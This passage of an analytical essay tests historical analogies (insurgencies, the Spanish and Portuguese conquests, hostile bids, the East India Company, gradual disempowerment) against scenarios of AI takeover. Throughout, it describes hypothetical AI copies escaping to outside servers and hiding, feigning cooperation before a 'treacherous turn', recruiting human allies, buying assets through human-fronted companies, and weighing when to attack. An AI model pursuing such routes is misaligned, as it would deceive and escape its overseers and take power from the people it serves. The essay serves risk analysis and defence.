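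*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an exercise in which the opposite happened. The players, who included AI experts and former officials, responded to an openly rogue AI by unplugging servers all over the world. This took them a few months, and by then a very smart AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost. Their verdict rests on what they assumed such an AI could do, so we can't use it to estimate how often a real one would succeed. But the exercise does show why a delay that could be disastrous with a strong system could be harmless with a weak one, since defenders could use the months to improve monitoring and tighten controls on chips.

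### Where AI systems differ from insurgents

Most insurgents want to govern a country or part of one, so a government can offer them autonomy, seats in parliament or an amnesty. Even so, Connable and Libicki cite an estimate that only a quarter to a third of modern civil wars reached negotiations. AI copies might accept computing time or a promise that nobody would delete them. But unlike a guerrilla, an AI can surrender while an identical copy stays hidden, so the government would struggle to know whether it had made peace with all of them. If both sides kept a deal, the result would not be a takeover by Ryan Greenblatt's definition.

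Insurgents also live among a population that feeds them, hides them and supplies recruits. Mao Zedong thought a movement was almost impossible to destroy once 15 to 25% of the people supported it. Because insurgents depend on this support, addressing the grievances behind a revolt is one of the best remedies governments have, and insurgents who kill civilians indiscriminately tend to lose. AI copies would depend more on chips and electricity than on popular support. Reforms that address grievances, such as land reform, would not weaken them, and public hatred would hurt them only if it led the people who run data centres to search harder. Lessons about popular support are therefore the least useful of the main lessons that past insurgencies offer for AI takeover.

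The most important difference may be that AI copies could become many times more capable during the conflict, for example by training better successors. Castro's fighters could become more numerous, but each remained about as capable as any other soldier. If the copies did improve that much, the median length of ten years would tell us very little. However, their opponents would also have AI systems, and far more chips to run and improve them on. The comparison with insurgents would hold if those systems stayed under human control and improved at least as fast as the copies, keeping the copies the weaker side, but it would no longer be useful if the copies pulled ahead.

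Past insurgencies may be a poor guide even to new human ones. *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency* (Metz, 2024) argues that Mao's "people's war" reflected the technology and politics of its time, and that future insurgents will be networked, global and active mainly online. An AI insurgency would look more like the insurgencies Metz forecasts than like the wars in RAND's tables, but nobody has a base rate for insurgencies of that kind.

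### The copies outside the company

For the test scenario, the five questions now have these answers:

1. The copies on outside servers act, from a position of weakness. Copies still inside the company could help them with information or money, much as a sympathetic clerk in a ministry might help guerrillas.
2. The copies first have to survive. To win, they must go on to control most of what humans control, so a permanent foothold on a few thousand servers would not be a takeover.
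3. The outcome depends on whether the copies can replace their losses faster than people find them, and on how long people will bear the cost of searching. It also depends on whose AI systems improve faster.
4. Defenders may have months or years between the first escape and any takeover. They may waste much of that time if the early signs look like ordinary crime.
5. People can reverse most of the copies' gains for as long as humans control the supply of chips and electricity. They may never be sure, however, that they have deleted the last copy.

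## AI takeover as a colonial conquest

In a colonial conquest, invaders from abroad seize a people's territory or government and exploit it. Like insurgents, the most famous conquerors of the sixteenth century started with far fewer fighters than their opponents. The median insurgency in RAND's data lasted ten years, but Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital just over two years after landing in Mexico. People who compare AI takeover to his conquest want to know how so few invaders won so quickly, and whether AI systems with only a modest advantage over humans could do the same.

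### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo (2020) made the comparison in detail in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written for the research group AI Impacts. He was arguing against a view he summarised in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. On that view, a new AI would start in a laboratory with little money and few other resources, so it would need god-like intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

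Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, aiming to conquer an empire of several million people. He entered its capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. In the summer of 1520 a revolt drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, but they found shelter and allies in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. When the final assault began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, facing 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

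Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor, Atahualpa, that he came in peace, then ambushed him, held him captive for months and killed him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors, crushed revolts and fought one another. They did not fully control the region until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, had the narrower aim of controlling ports without conquering the empires behind them. In 1506 he helped his king plan to seize ports around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade, and to shut out everyone else. He had carried out the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons.

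Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, despite four handicaps:

1. It has only a tiny fraction of the world's resources and power.
2. Its technology, strategy and diplomacy are better than its opponents', but not much better.
3. It knows very little about the world when the conquest begins.
4. It is disunited. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

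He therefore thinks an AI takeover in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes assume. He adds that he is not a historian, that one set of cases proves nothing about AI, and that by calling the conquerors successful he means only that they achieved their goals.

### How a small force can grow

Kokotajlo's explanation resembles Naunihal Singh's account of coups. In his talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror persuades people to obey him. To do this, the conqueror has to become a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. He can beat his rivals one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next battle.

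A simple model shows how much a small advantage can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a commander starts with 500 fighters, always meets an army the size of his own, and recruits half of each army he beats. If we ignore his losses, 13 victories in a row give him about 97,000 fighters. His chance of winning all 13 battles is about 1% if he has a 70% chance of winning each one, about 25% if he has a 90% chance, and about 51% if he has a 95% chance.

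This supports Kokotajlo's second conclusion, since a somewhat better army has a far better chance of completing the campaign. But even a commander who wins nine battles in ten will usually fail to complete it. More than half of these failures come in the first five battles, when he has at most about 2,500 fighters and historians have little reason to write about him.

Under this model, the conquest of Mexico also shows that an AI would not need to start out stronger than everyone else combined, although it might need a coalition about that strong before it could win. Cortés did not begin with more power than the Aztecs, but his coalition may have been as large as theirs by the time it won.

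### What decided the outcome

The Aztecs and Incas had never faced horses, steel or gunpowder. Kokotajlo thinks these mattered but can't fully explain the Spanish conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. After Kokotajlo's talk, a listener, Daniel Filan, suggested that armour Aztec weapons could not pierce would be a god-like power in one sense, because its wearers could do harm without suffering any. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the expedition was nearly destroyed several times.

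The conquerors' opponents could also learn to use the new weapons. R. Alan Covey's history of the Spanish conquest describes Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder (reviewed in Dyck 2024, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*). Humans might likewise copy new technology that AI systems used against them, if the war lasted long enough.

Matthew Barnett, replying to Kokotajlo online, argued that disease mattered more than weapons or strategy. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Smallpox also devastated Tenochtitlan before the final assault. Most Spaniards had some immunity, which Indigenous Americans lacked. If Barnett is right, the conquests are better precedents for AI systems creating a pandemic than for AI systems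 winning through slightly better planning.

Kokotajlo had two answers. First, no plague helped Afonso, so a small force could win without one. Second, if disease destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, invaders who had faced odds of 10,000 to 1 would still face odds of 1,000 to 1. Barnett replied that Afonso had mostly captured trading ports. Barnett also argued that a society that loses 90% of its people loses the chain of command that lets the survivors fight together, so its strength could fall by far more than 90%.

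Kokotajlo at first conceded a limit to his conclusions, applying them only to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew that limit after reading three long histories, and now says his original claims were correct. He had noted that Cortés controlled the Aztec emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and that the disease killed Cortés's allies too. He put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at more than 10%, and possibly more than 50%.

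That range leaves much of the dispute open. If the true figure were 15%, disease would have turned a probable defeat into a victory, which is close to what Barnett claimed. The Portuguese case is better evidence because it shows that a small force with good ships could take ports without help from an epidemic, though not that it could have taken an empire.

### Whose conquest it was

Many historians now reject the question that makes these cases seem so surprising, which is how a few Spaniards defeated massive empires. According to Dyck, scholars have asked it for much of the past five centuries, but it is misleading because so many of the people who fought on the Spanish side were not Spanish. Matthew Restall made this case to a wide audience in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, Restall sees the conquest as in many respects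 a civil war between natives.

Kokotajlo's own figures fit this view, with Spaniards making up between 0.5% and 1.2% of Cortés's side in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the city's fall as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war, in which peoples such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards to further their own political aims. Restall has since criticised his own use of the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often forged the alliances.

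*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, criticizes Restall for sometimes attacking straw men and for targeting many myths that earlier historians had already taken apart. But this is mainly a complaint about originality, and it suggests that his corrections were not eccentric.

Kokotajlo's reading included a nineteenth-century history by William Prescott. Dyck criticizes Prescott's tradition for presenting European men as the main actors and indigenous people as barbarous enemies or victims. Kokotajlo's reading therefore tests his argument less well on the role of allies than the newer histories would.

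The newer histories weaken Kokotajlo's first conclusion, because the force that won was not small, but they strengthen his claim that conquest is largely diplomacy. He suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. That group would win, and by the end its advisers would be the real rulers.

Whether people would join such a side depends partly on how they expect it to treat them, as it did for Singh's officers. Accounts differ on how the Spaniards' allies fared. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points instead to substantial long-term benefits for those allies, and suggests that AI systems might keep promises to humans to gain a reputation for honesty. Rinke finds that life improved for some of the peoples the Aztecs had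 ruled, though perhaps only briefly. An AI could therefore find willing human partners even if most of them later regretted helping it.

### Deception and divided opponents

Cortés and Pizarro both seized a ruler who had agreed to meet them. Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans were better at this kind of treachery because they had more practice. Pizarro had spoken to Cortés before setting out, but the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* likens the capture of the Aztec emperor to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it expects to win.

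AI systems would lack this advantage in experience, since none has taken over a world before. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for it. Humans would also be better informed than the Incas were, because they have long discussed whether an AI might only pretend to cooperate, but knowing about a trick does not always help someone recognise it in time.

Divisions among the defenders gave the Spaniards allies, but some divided peoples were harder to conquer. According to *Spanish Conquest of Yucatán*, on the history site MyHistorian, the Yucatán Maya lived in roughly sixteen independent states, with no single capital to capture or supreme ruler to depose. Francisco de Montejo began his campaign in 1527, and the Maya repeatedly drove him back to the coast. His son made lasting progress only in the early 1540s.

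The easiest target seems to have been an empire with one ruler and many resentful subjects. Today's world has no emperor whose capture would paralyse everyone else, which makes it more like Yucatán. But many governments are rivals, so AI systems could look for allies among them. A few companies also run much of the world's computing, and taking control of them might be closer to capturing an emperor.

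### How complete the conquests were

The dates of these conquests depend on what counts as the end of one. Cortés took Tenochtitlan in 1521, but the Itza, a Maya people in what is now Guatemala, stayed independent until 1697. *The Last Maya Kingdom* (Learn, 2026) attributes their survival to violent resistance, alliances and diplomacy. *The Conquest of the Last Maya Kingdom* (Stanford University Press) describes years of struggle after the capture of their capital, including a Maya revolt in 1704.

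Other peoples resisted for longer. Far Outliers' *Spanish Conquest Never Complete* (2012) quotes Restall's account of several. The Araucanians of Chile fought on into the nineteenth century, and the Charrúa of Uruguay until a massacre in the 1830s. In 1847 the Maya of Yucatán pushed the colonial frontier back to its sixteenth-century position.

In the same passage, Restall explains that most people under Spanish rule also kept some control over their own lives, and for centuries lived in their own communities, spoke their own languages and obeyed their own elders. The Spaniards generally preferred this because few of them were farmers and they needed native labour and food. If an AI takeover followed this pattern, people might keep their mayors and local courts while AI systems controlled the armies and took most of what the economy produced.

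These facts don't show that the conquests failed. People may lose their last realistic chance to expel an invader long before he controls every village, and anyone trying to prevent a takeover should care most about when that chance is lost. But that moment is easier to identify afterwards. The Itza could not have concluded from the fall of distant Tenochtitlan in 1521 that their own defeat was certain, and they were not conquered until 1697.

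A slow conquest also gives defenders time to adapt. Japan faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s, modernised its army and economy, and avoided becoming a colony. Whether humans could do the same would depend on how quickly the AI systems improved in the meantime.

### Counting the failures

Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso all succeeded, so using them to judge how often small forces win risks selection on success. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his conclusion. He says that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no second Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He also points out that three such victories by people from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence.

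When he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that similar conquests had happened elsewhere at around the same time, and a short search turned up the Portuguese example, Afonso. This is some evidence that Europeans of the period shared an advantage. But he was searching for a success, and he could have found one even if most small expeditions failed.

When someone asked about conquerors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. Two more failures are Montejo's first campaigns and an attempt to conquer Peru by Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, which is covered in one of the books Dyck reviews. Kokotajlo also says that "dozens" of conquerors came after his three and were less successful but still very successful. The table uses 24 for "dozens".

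| What is counted | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three conquests | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| The same, plus the 6 to 12 parties that he guesses died | 3 | 9 to 15 | 20% to 33% |
| The same, plus Montejo's first campaigns and Alvarado's attempt on Peru | 3 | 11 to 17 | 18% to 27% |
| The same, plus 24 lesser conquests | 27 | 35 to 41 | 66% to 77% |

None of these rates is a reliable estimate, because none comes from a complete count of expeditions. The table shows only how much the rate depends on which expeditions are included. Adding the failures lowers it by more than two thirds, and then adding the lesser successes raises it again.

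If we count peoples instead of expeditions, the Spaniards quickly conquered two of nine, or 22%. The Aztecs and Incas lost their empires within about two generations. The Itza, Araucanians, Charrúa, Yaqui, Seminoles and Guatusos-Malekus, along with the native peoples of Argentina whom Restall mentions (counted here as one), were still holding out long afterwards. But Restall chose his examples because they held out, so this list is biased in the opposite direction from Kokotajlo's. Weighting each people by population would make the rate far higher, because the Aztec and Inca empires were so populous.

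It is also unclear which voyages were attempts at conquest. Spanish expeditions reached Yucatán in 1517 and 1518 without conquering it. Someone could call them either failed conquests or successful scouting trips that made Cortés's expedition possible.

The three cases still show that a conqueror can win from a much weaker starting position. We can't infer from them whether such conquerors win one time in two or one time in fifty, and we need that rate to forecast AI takeover.

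### Several conquerors at once

In the Scramble for Africa in the late nineteenth century, European powers divided most of the continent among themselves. They negotiated with one another over territory and drew borders with little regard for the people who lived there. James Miller uses the Scramble in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that matches dangers from superintelligent AI with past events. He expects a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals to divide up the world's physical and computing resources with similar disregard for people.

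Miller compares a single AI to all the imperial powers together, but the comparison is more informative about several AIs. Britain and France both colonized parts of Africa despite their rivalry, which is a reason to doubt that rival AI systems would keep each other in check, as people sometimes hope. Kokotajlo similarly expects that AI systems could conquer the world while competing fiercely with each other.

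But the Scramble is poor evidence for his claim about small advantages. Europeans had traded on African coasts for centuries without conquering much of the interior, partly because tropical diseases killed them and their horses. By the late nineteenth century they had quinine against malaria and steamboats that could go upriver. The Scramble therefore suggests that rivalry between conquerors offers little protection once they are much stronger than everyone else, but it doesn't show what happens when they are only slightly stronger.

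In that case, rivalry might help the defenders. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues that Cortés attacked early because he feared that another European would conquer the Aztecs first, and that he could easily have lost. An AI that feared its rivals might also attack before it was ready. Suppose it would succeed with probability *p*₁ if it attacked now and *p*₂ if it waited, but that while it waited, a rival would take everything with probability *q*. It does better by attacking now if:

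*p*₁ > (1 − *q*) × *p*₂

If an AI system's chances of success were 30% now and 80% later, it would attack now whenever it put the risk from rivals above 62.5%. That attack would have a 70% chance of failing, and a failed attack could persuade governments to act. The essay lists its assumptions, including that several AI systems compete and that none suddenly becomes overwhelmingly powerful. In the test scenario the copies share one aim, so any pressure to attack early would have to come from other developers' systems.

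### Conquerors built by the people they conquer

Cortés came from a society that the Aztecs could neither reach nor influence. Kokotajlo points out that his three conquerors won largely without support from home, though Afonso had more than the other two. But Spain could keep sending expeditions. If each of five expeditions had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* says the Aztecs might have beaten Cortés but had no realistic chance against determined colonisation over the long run.

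Unlike colonial conquerors, AI systems have no distant homeland. If humans defeated a first takeover attempt, the second would probably come from a model that humans had trained in the meantime. The Aztecs could not stop Spain from building more ships, but governments could stop developers from training such a model, or require stronger safeguards first. They would have to do so in every country with a capable developer, which would make this advantage hard to use.

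Humans also house the AI systems and supply their electricity, but this gives them only limited protection against a takeover. The Spaniards ruled for centuries while relying on native food and labour. Villagers who refused to feed them risked violence, and no single village could starve them all.

An AI's dependence on electricity is more immediate. When the Aztecs turned against Cortés in 1520, he fought his way out of their city, but a copy of an AI stops as soon as someone cuts the power to its server. Humans who recognised the danger and acted together would be in a much stronger position than the Aztecs were.

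In other ways, AI systems might start with more than Cortés had. He knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing about politics, war and persuasion. AI systems could also have a much larger advantage in planning than he did. Miller expects a superintelligent AI to have a far greater advantage over humans than Cortés had over the Aztecs. But if we assume an advantage that large, the conclusion that AI could take over follows mostly from that assumption, and the conquest of Mexico adds little support. Kokotajlo's cases are most useful for judging AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than the people and other AI systems opposing them.

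### A conquest in the test scenario

If the copies took over by conquest, the five questions would have these answers:

1. The copies act together with the human groups that side with them. They are outsiders in their aims, but unlike Cortés they start inside the society they want to control.
2. The copies win when most people and institutions obey them or their human partners. Control of a few data centres would be more like Afonso's control of ports, and would count as a takeover only if it let them control most of the rest.
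3. The outcome depends on how many humans join them and on how large their advantage is in planning and technology. If Barnett is right about smallpox, it may depend more on whether something else has already thrown human society into chaos.
4. Defenders may have months or years of warning, but could misread it. The Aztecs knew about Cortés soon after he landed and still let him into their capital. An alliance between a government and its AI advisers might look just as harmless.
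5. People could win back some territory or autonomy long afterwards, as the Maya of Yucatán did in 1847. But neither the Aztec nor the Inca empire ever returned, so the best time to reverse a conquest is before the conqueror has gathered his allies.

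## AI takeover as a corporate takeover

In a corporate takeover, a buyer gains control of a company by acquiring most of its shares. Nobody has to fight, and the previous owners leave with money. People who liken AI takeover to business sometimes mean this kind of purchase, but they may also mean a company that comes to rule a country, as the East India Company did in India. Others mean an ordinary large corporation, which they see as an agent that can outperform any individual and that nobody fully controls. These three comparisons lead to different conclusions about AI.

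### How a hostile bid works

A bid is friendly if the target company's board recommends that shareholders accept it, and hostile if the board does not, as Scarf and Colla explain in *Hostile takeover bids*. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, which trade at $10 each. A hostile bid for it might go like this:

1. The bidder buys a small stake on the stock market. It then offers all shareholders $13 a share, on condition that it ends up with more than half of the shares.
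2. The board tells shareholders to refuse. The directors may believe that the company is worth more, or they may want to keep their jobs.
3. The board defends itself. It may look for a friendlier buyer, sell the assets that the bidder wants, or use a "poison pill", which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a set limit.
4. Each shareholder decides whether to sell. If enough of them do, the bidder can outvote everyone else and replace the board.

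A poison pill can be very effective because it dilutes the bidder's stake. If the bidder holds 15 million of a company's 100 million shares when the pill takes effect, and the other shareholders buy one new share for each share they own, the total rises to 185 million and the bidder's stake falls from 15% to about 8%.

Not every board may use such defences. According to Armour and Skeel's *Who writes the rules for hostile takeovers, and why?*, the UK prohibits defensive tactics by the target's managers, while the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, gives managers a good deal of freedom. *The Evolution of Hostile Takeover Regimes in Developed and Emerging Markets* (Armour, Jacobs and Milhaupt, 2011) describes how Delaware's courts became the main source of the American rules, while a private body took on that role in the UK. In both countries, a third party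 decides what the bidder and the target may do.

### How often hostile bids succeed

According to figures from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, 43% of hostile bids in the UK between 1990 and 2005 succeeded, compared with 24% in the United States. The article attributes much of this gap to the British ban on takeover defences. The two countries differ in other ways, but if the article is right, rules written in advance can substantially reduce an attacker's chances.

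The board's advice also seems to matter. In HSF Kramer's *Towns under siege…hostile takeover bids one year on* (2017), a law firm's survey, control passed in only 20% of the hostile bids that the board opposed throughout, but in all of those where the board changed its mind. This doesn't prove that boards decide the outcome, since a board may change its advice because the bidder has raised its price or because the directors expect to lose.

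Like the success rate of coups, these figures depend on what people count. In the Cato data, hostile bids made up less than 1% of announced takeovers in either country. Scarf and Colla write that most takeover bids are hostile, but they include any bid that the board does not recommend when it is first announced, even if the board agrees a week later. Such bids are often just the start of a negotiation.

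On the Cato figures, fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to buy a company were hostile. An AI system trying to acquire companies would probably do what human buyers do and offer the managers a deal they liked. The managers' consent would be weak evidence of whether the rest of humanity approved.

### Buying control from willing sellers

The copies in the test scenario could try to buy their way to power. They might earn money online, set up companies with human directors, and have those companies acquire data centres and power stations, all without breaking into anything. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a possible future in which AI systems gain little power because they have no property, vote or pay. Human directors would give the copies a way around the lack of property, at least until somebody checked who was instructing the directors.

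Sellers can also end up with a result that none of them wants. Suppose shareholders think their shares are worth $14 if the company stays independent and only $8 if an AI-controlled bidder takes over. The bidder offers $13, and buys only if it gets a majority. Each shareholder then faces these payoffs:

| | Bid succeeds | Bid fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to sell | $13 | $14 |
| Refuses to sell | $8 | $14 |

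Unless her own shares decide the outcome, a shareholder never does worse by agreeing to sell, and she does $5 better if the bid succeeds. If everyone reasons this way, the bid succeeds and they all lose a dollar a share. Rules can reduce the pressure to sell, for example by making a successful bidder keep its offer open so that shareholders can wait for the result before deciding. But nobody applies such rules to the sale of thousands of separate firms, farms and power stations. Each owner might accept a good price from an AI system while wishing the others would refuse.

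Buying most of the world would also take time. If AI-controlled companies own a share *s* of the world's assets, and their holdings grow at a yearly rate *g* while the total grows at *w*, their share after *t* years is:

*s* × ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *w*))ᵗ

If companies controlled by AI systems started with 1% of all assets and their holdings grew at 20% a year, while total assets grew at 3%, they would own half of all assets after about 26 years. At 50% a year, they would need a little over ten years. Governments would have a long warning if they could tell which companies AI systems controlled.

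Even then, ownership would not amount to an AI takeover. A bidder who buys a company can run it only because courts and police recognise the purchase, and the same authorities can block the deal, tax the profits or confiscate the assets. A hostile bidder does not need to control these authorities, but AI systems attempting a takeover would. The comparison with hostile bids is therefore a good guide to how AI systems might acquire a large part of the economy, but a poor guide to how they would go on to control the state.

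### The East India Company

The East India Company did take that further step. It began in 1600, when Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it mainly traded in India, working from fortified coastal bases. In 1756 the nawab (ruler) of Bengal captured its base at Calcutta. Robert Clive, who led the Company's troops, retook the town and plotted against the nawab with some of Bengal's bankers and Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. When the armies met at Plassey in June 1757, Mir Jafar's soldiers stood aside. Clive won with about 3,000 men against a far larger army, and Mir Jafar became nawab with the Company's backing.

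In 1765, after the Company won another victory, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for a yearly payment. This was more valuable than a friendly ruler, because the Company could now buy Bengal's goods with Bengal's own taxes and spend the rest on soldiers. Bengal still had a nawab, but he had lost the money and the army that gave his office power. Within a century, the Company ruled or dominated most of India.

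People who fear AI takeover can find much in this history to support their case. The Company went from a trading licence to sovereignty through steps that could each seem limited: a fort to protect a warehouse, an alliance with a general, a contract to collect taxes. The grant of 1765 was even legal, though the emperor was in no position to refuse it. A government that hired AI systems to collect its taxes or guard its borders would also have a contract, but the contract would protect it only while it could still dismiss the systems.

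People who doubt that an AI takeover would last can point to the East India Company's later decline. By 1773 the Company was close to bankruptcy, and Parliament lent it money and began to regulate how it governed. In 1784 Parliament put the Company's political decisions under a government board, in 1813 it ended the monopoly on trade with India, and in 1833 it stopped the Company from trading altogether. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown in 1858. The Company had employed more than 200,000 soldiers before the rebellion, but its directors never turned them on Parliament. The directors lived in London under British law, and most of the army's officers were British.

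Parliament had leverage over the East India Company partly because the Company's men had families in London, a tie that copies of an AI would lack. The Company also relied on Britain for its charter and for credit, which is a closer parallel, since AI systems would rely on people for chips and electricity. A government would lose that leverage if the copies found their own supplies or came to control the people who provided them.

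The recovery was also slow, and it did not restore Indian rule. Parliament took 85 years from its first major intervention to remove the Company from government, and Indians then lived under the Crown until 1947. The precedent is fairly reassuring if humanity's position resembles Parliament's, but bleak if it resembles Bengal's, where a foreign state replaced a foreign company. Different people could be in each position within a single AI takeover. For example, the government of the country that housed the data centres might win back control and keep it for itself.

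The East India Company is also famous because it succeeded, and most trading companies never governed anyone. Those that did commonly lost power to a state. The Dutch state took over the Dutch East India Company's possessions around 1800, and the Hudson's Bay Company's territory passed to Canada in 1870. These examples fit the reassuring reading, but like Kokotajlo's three conquerors, they are a few well-known cases and can't supply a base rate. The label "corporate takeover" is also open to dispute, since a general betraying his ruler and taking his place is very like a coup.

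### Corporations as agents

A corporation can have some of the features that people fear in AI without governing a country. Its members can't always control it, as when Apple's board pushed out Steve Jobs, the company's co-founder. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher whom Barnett (2024) quotes in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, observes that corporations often pursue things that are not simply an average of what their members want. Corporations can also do things that no individual can. Robert Miles's video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* gives the example of SpaceX, which designs better rockets than any single engineer could. But the video adds that being superhuman in one domain doesn't make something a general superintelligence, since a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

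Grace uses corporations to challenge the usual argument for existential risk from AI. According to that argument, advanced AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will probably conflict badly with human ones, and the systems will be capable enough to take control of the future. Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" and finds that nearly all of the argument still works. Companies pursue goals because it is profitable. A company that pursues only revenue may be useful for a while and then harm society, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the right goal instead. Companies can also out-think any one person and accumulate power. Yet few people expect corporations to destroy humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much, although she still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

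Her critics reply that corporations lack the features that would make AI dangerous. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, a company is far better than one person only at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner. It gains much less where the work depends on a single train of thought. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could not have played Go far above the level of its best player. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team drawn from the whole world.

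Companies also think no faster than their staff. *Are corporations superintelligent?* argues that corporations come closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but lack speed superintelligence. An AI system could have both, because its developer can copy it and run it faster.

The most important reply for takeover is that a corporation needs people's consent. Arbital notes that even tobacco companies consist of humans who might balk at a plan that would kill them. An employee who murdered a rival's chief executive would risk prison, while the shareholders would collect much of the benefit. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) adds that a company contains only a small part of humanity and loses much of its potential to poor coordination, so it has no clear route to becoming more powerful than everyone else.

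Grace anticipated such replies. She writes that if these differences keep corporations safe, the argument for AI risk has to include them. That seems right, and including them makes the argument more precise. The danger would come from AI systems that think much faster than people, coordinate better than employees do, and no longer need human staff. A system with none of these features would be much closer to a corporation, and Grace's objection would apply to it in full. Arbital's list of differences describes an extreme case, a hypothetical AI that can redesign its own mind and whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it can't show how much a less extreme system would differ from a corporation.

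Another response questions whether corporations are the right organisations to examine. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company, and that governments have built nuclear arsenals and caused great disasters. It also suggests that companies may look harmless because governments restrain them, for instance by not letting them own nuclear weapons. The East India Company supports this suggestion, since it raised an army and ruled where no local government could restrain it. The good record of modern companies may therefore depend on strong states, so it offers little reassurance if AI systems could weaken the state.

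### Losing influence without a seizure of power

If corporations are safe because they need people, they may become less safe as AI does more of their work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, through votes and purchases, and partly because they need human work to function.

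Their example of the economy shows how the second safeguard could fail. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of GDP. Companies produce what people want because people earn wages and spend them. If AI systems did the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make things for people who could no longer pay. A company that kept humans in charge out of principle would lose business to rivals that did not.

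Governments could drift in the same way. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which can ignore its population. They also warn that fixing a problem in one part of society can create a weakness in another. For example, if the state paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

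People might not notice much of this at first. In the milder version, they grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the more extreme one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Neither version requires any AI system to plot or disobey, so making each system follow its instructions would not be enough to prevent this kind of takeover. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

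It is debatable whether this would be an AI takeover. Bales's definition excludes it, because no AI system actively seizes power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise separates gradual loss of control from sudden takeover, and treats the gradual kind as an unintentional process that involves many AI systems and has no single defining event. AI systems could still end up controlling most of what humans now control. People would have chosen many of the steps, as the shareholders chose to sell, without wanting the result.

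In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account treats people as onlookers. He argues that the account includes plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in creative industries have gone on strike for rules about AI. Jedlička expects more of this, since many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions.

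Jedlička's examples make a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that resistance would work. Power looms spread despite the Luddites, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Strikes succeed when employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that advantage. They also suggest that governments could use AI to predict protests and stop them early. Jedlička objects that they assume this would hold off a revolution, and so say little about how a serious conflict might unfold. The disagreement is largely about timing. People could change the rules if they organise while companies and armies still need them, but may have nothing left to withhold if they wait until nobody does.

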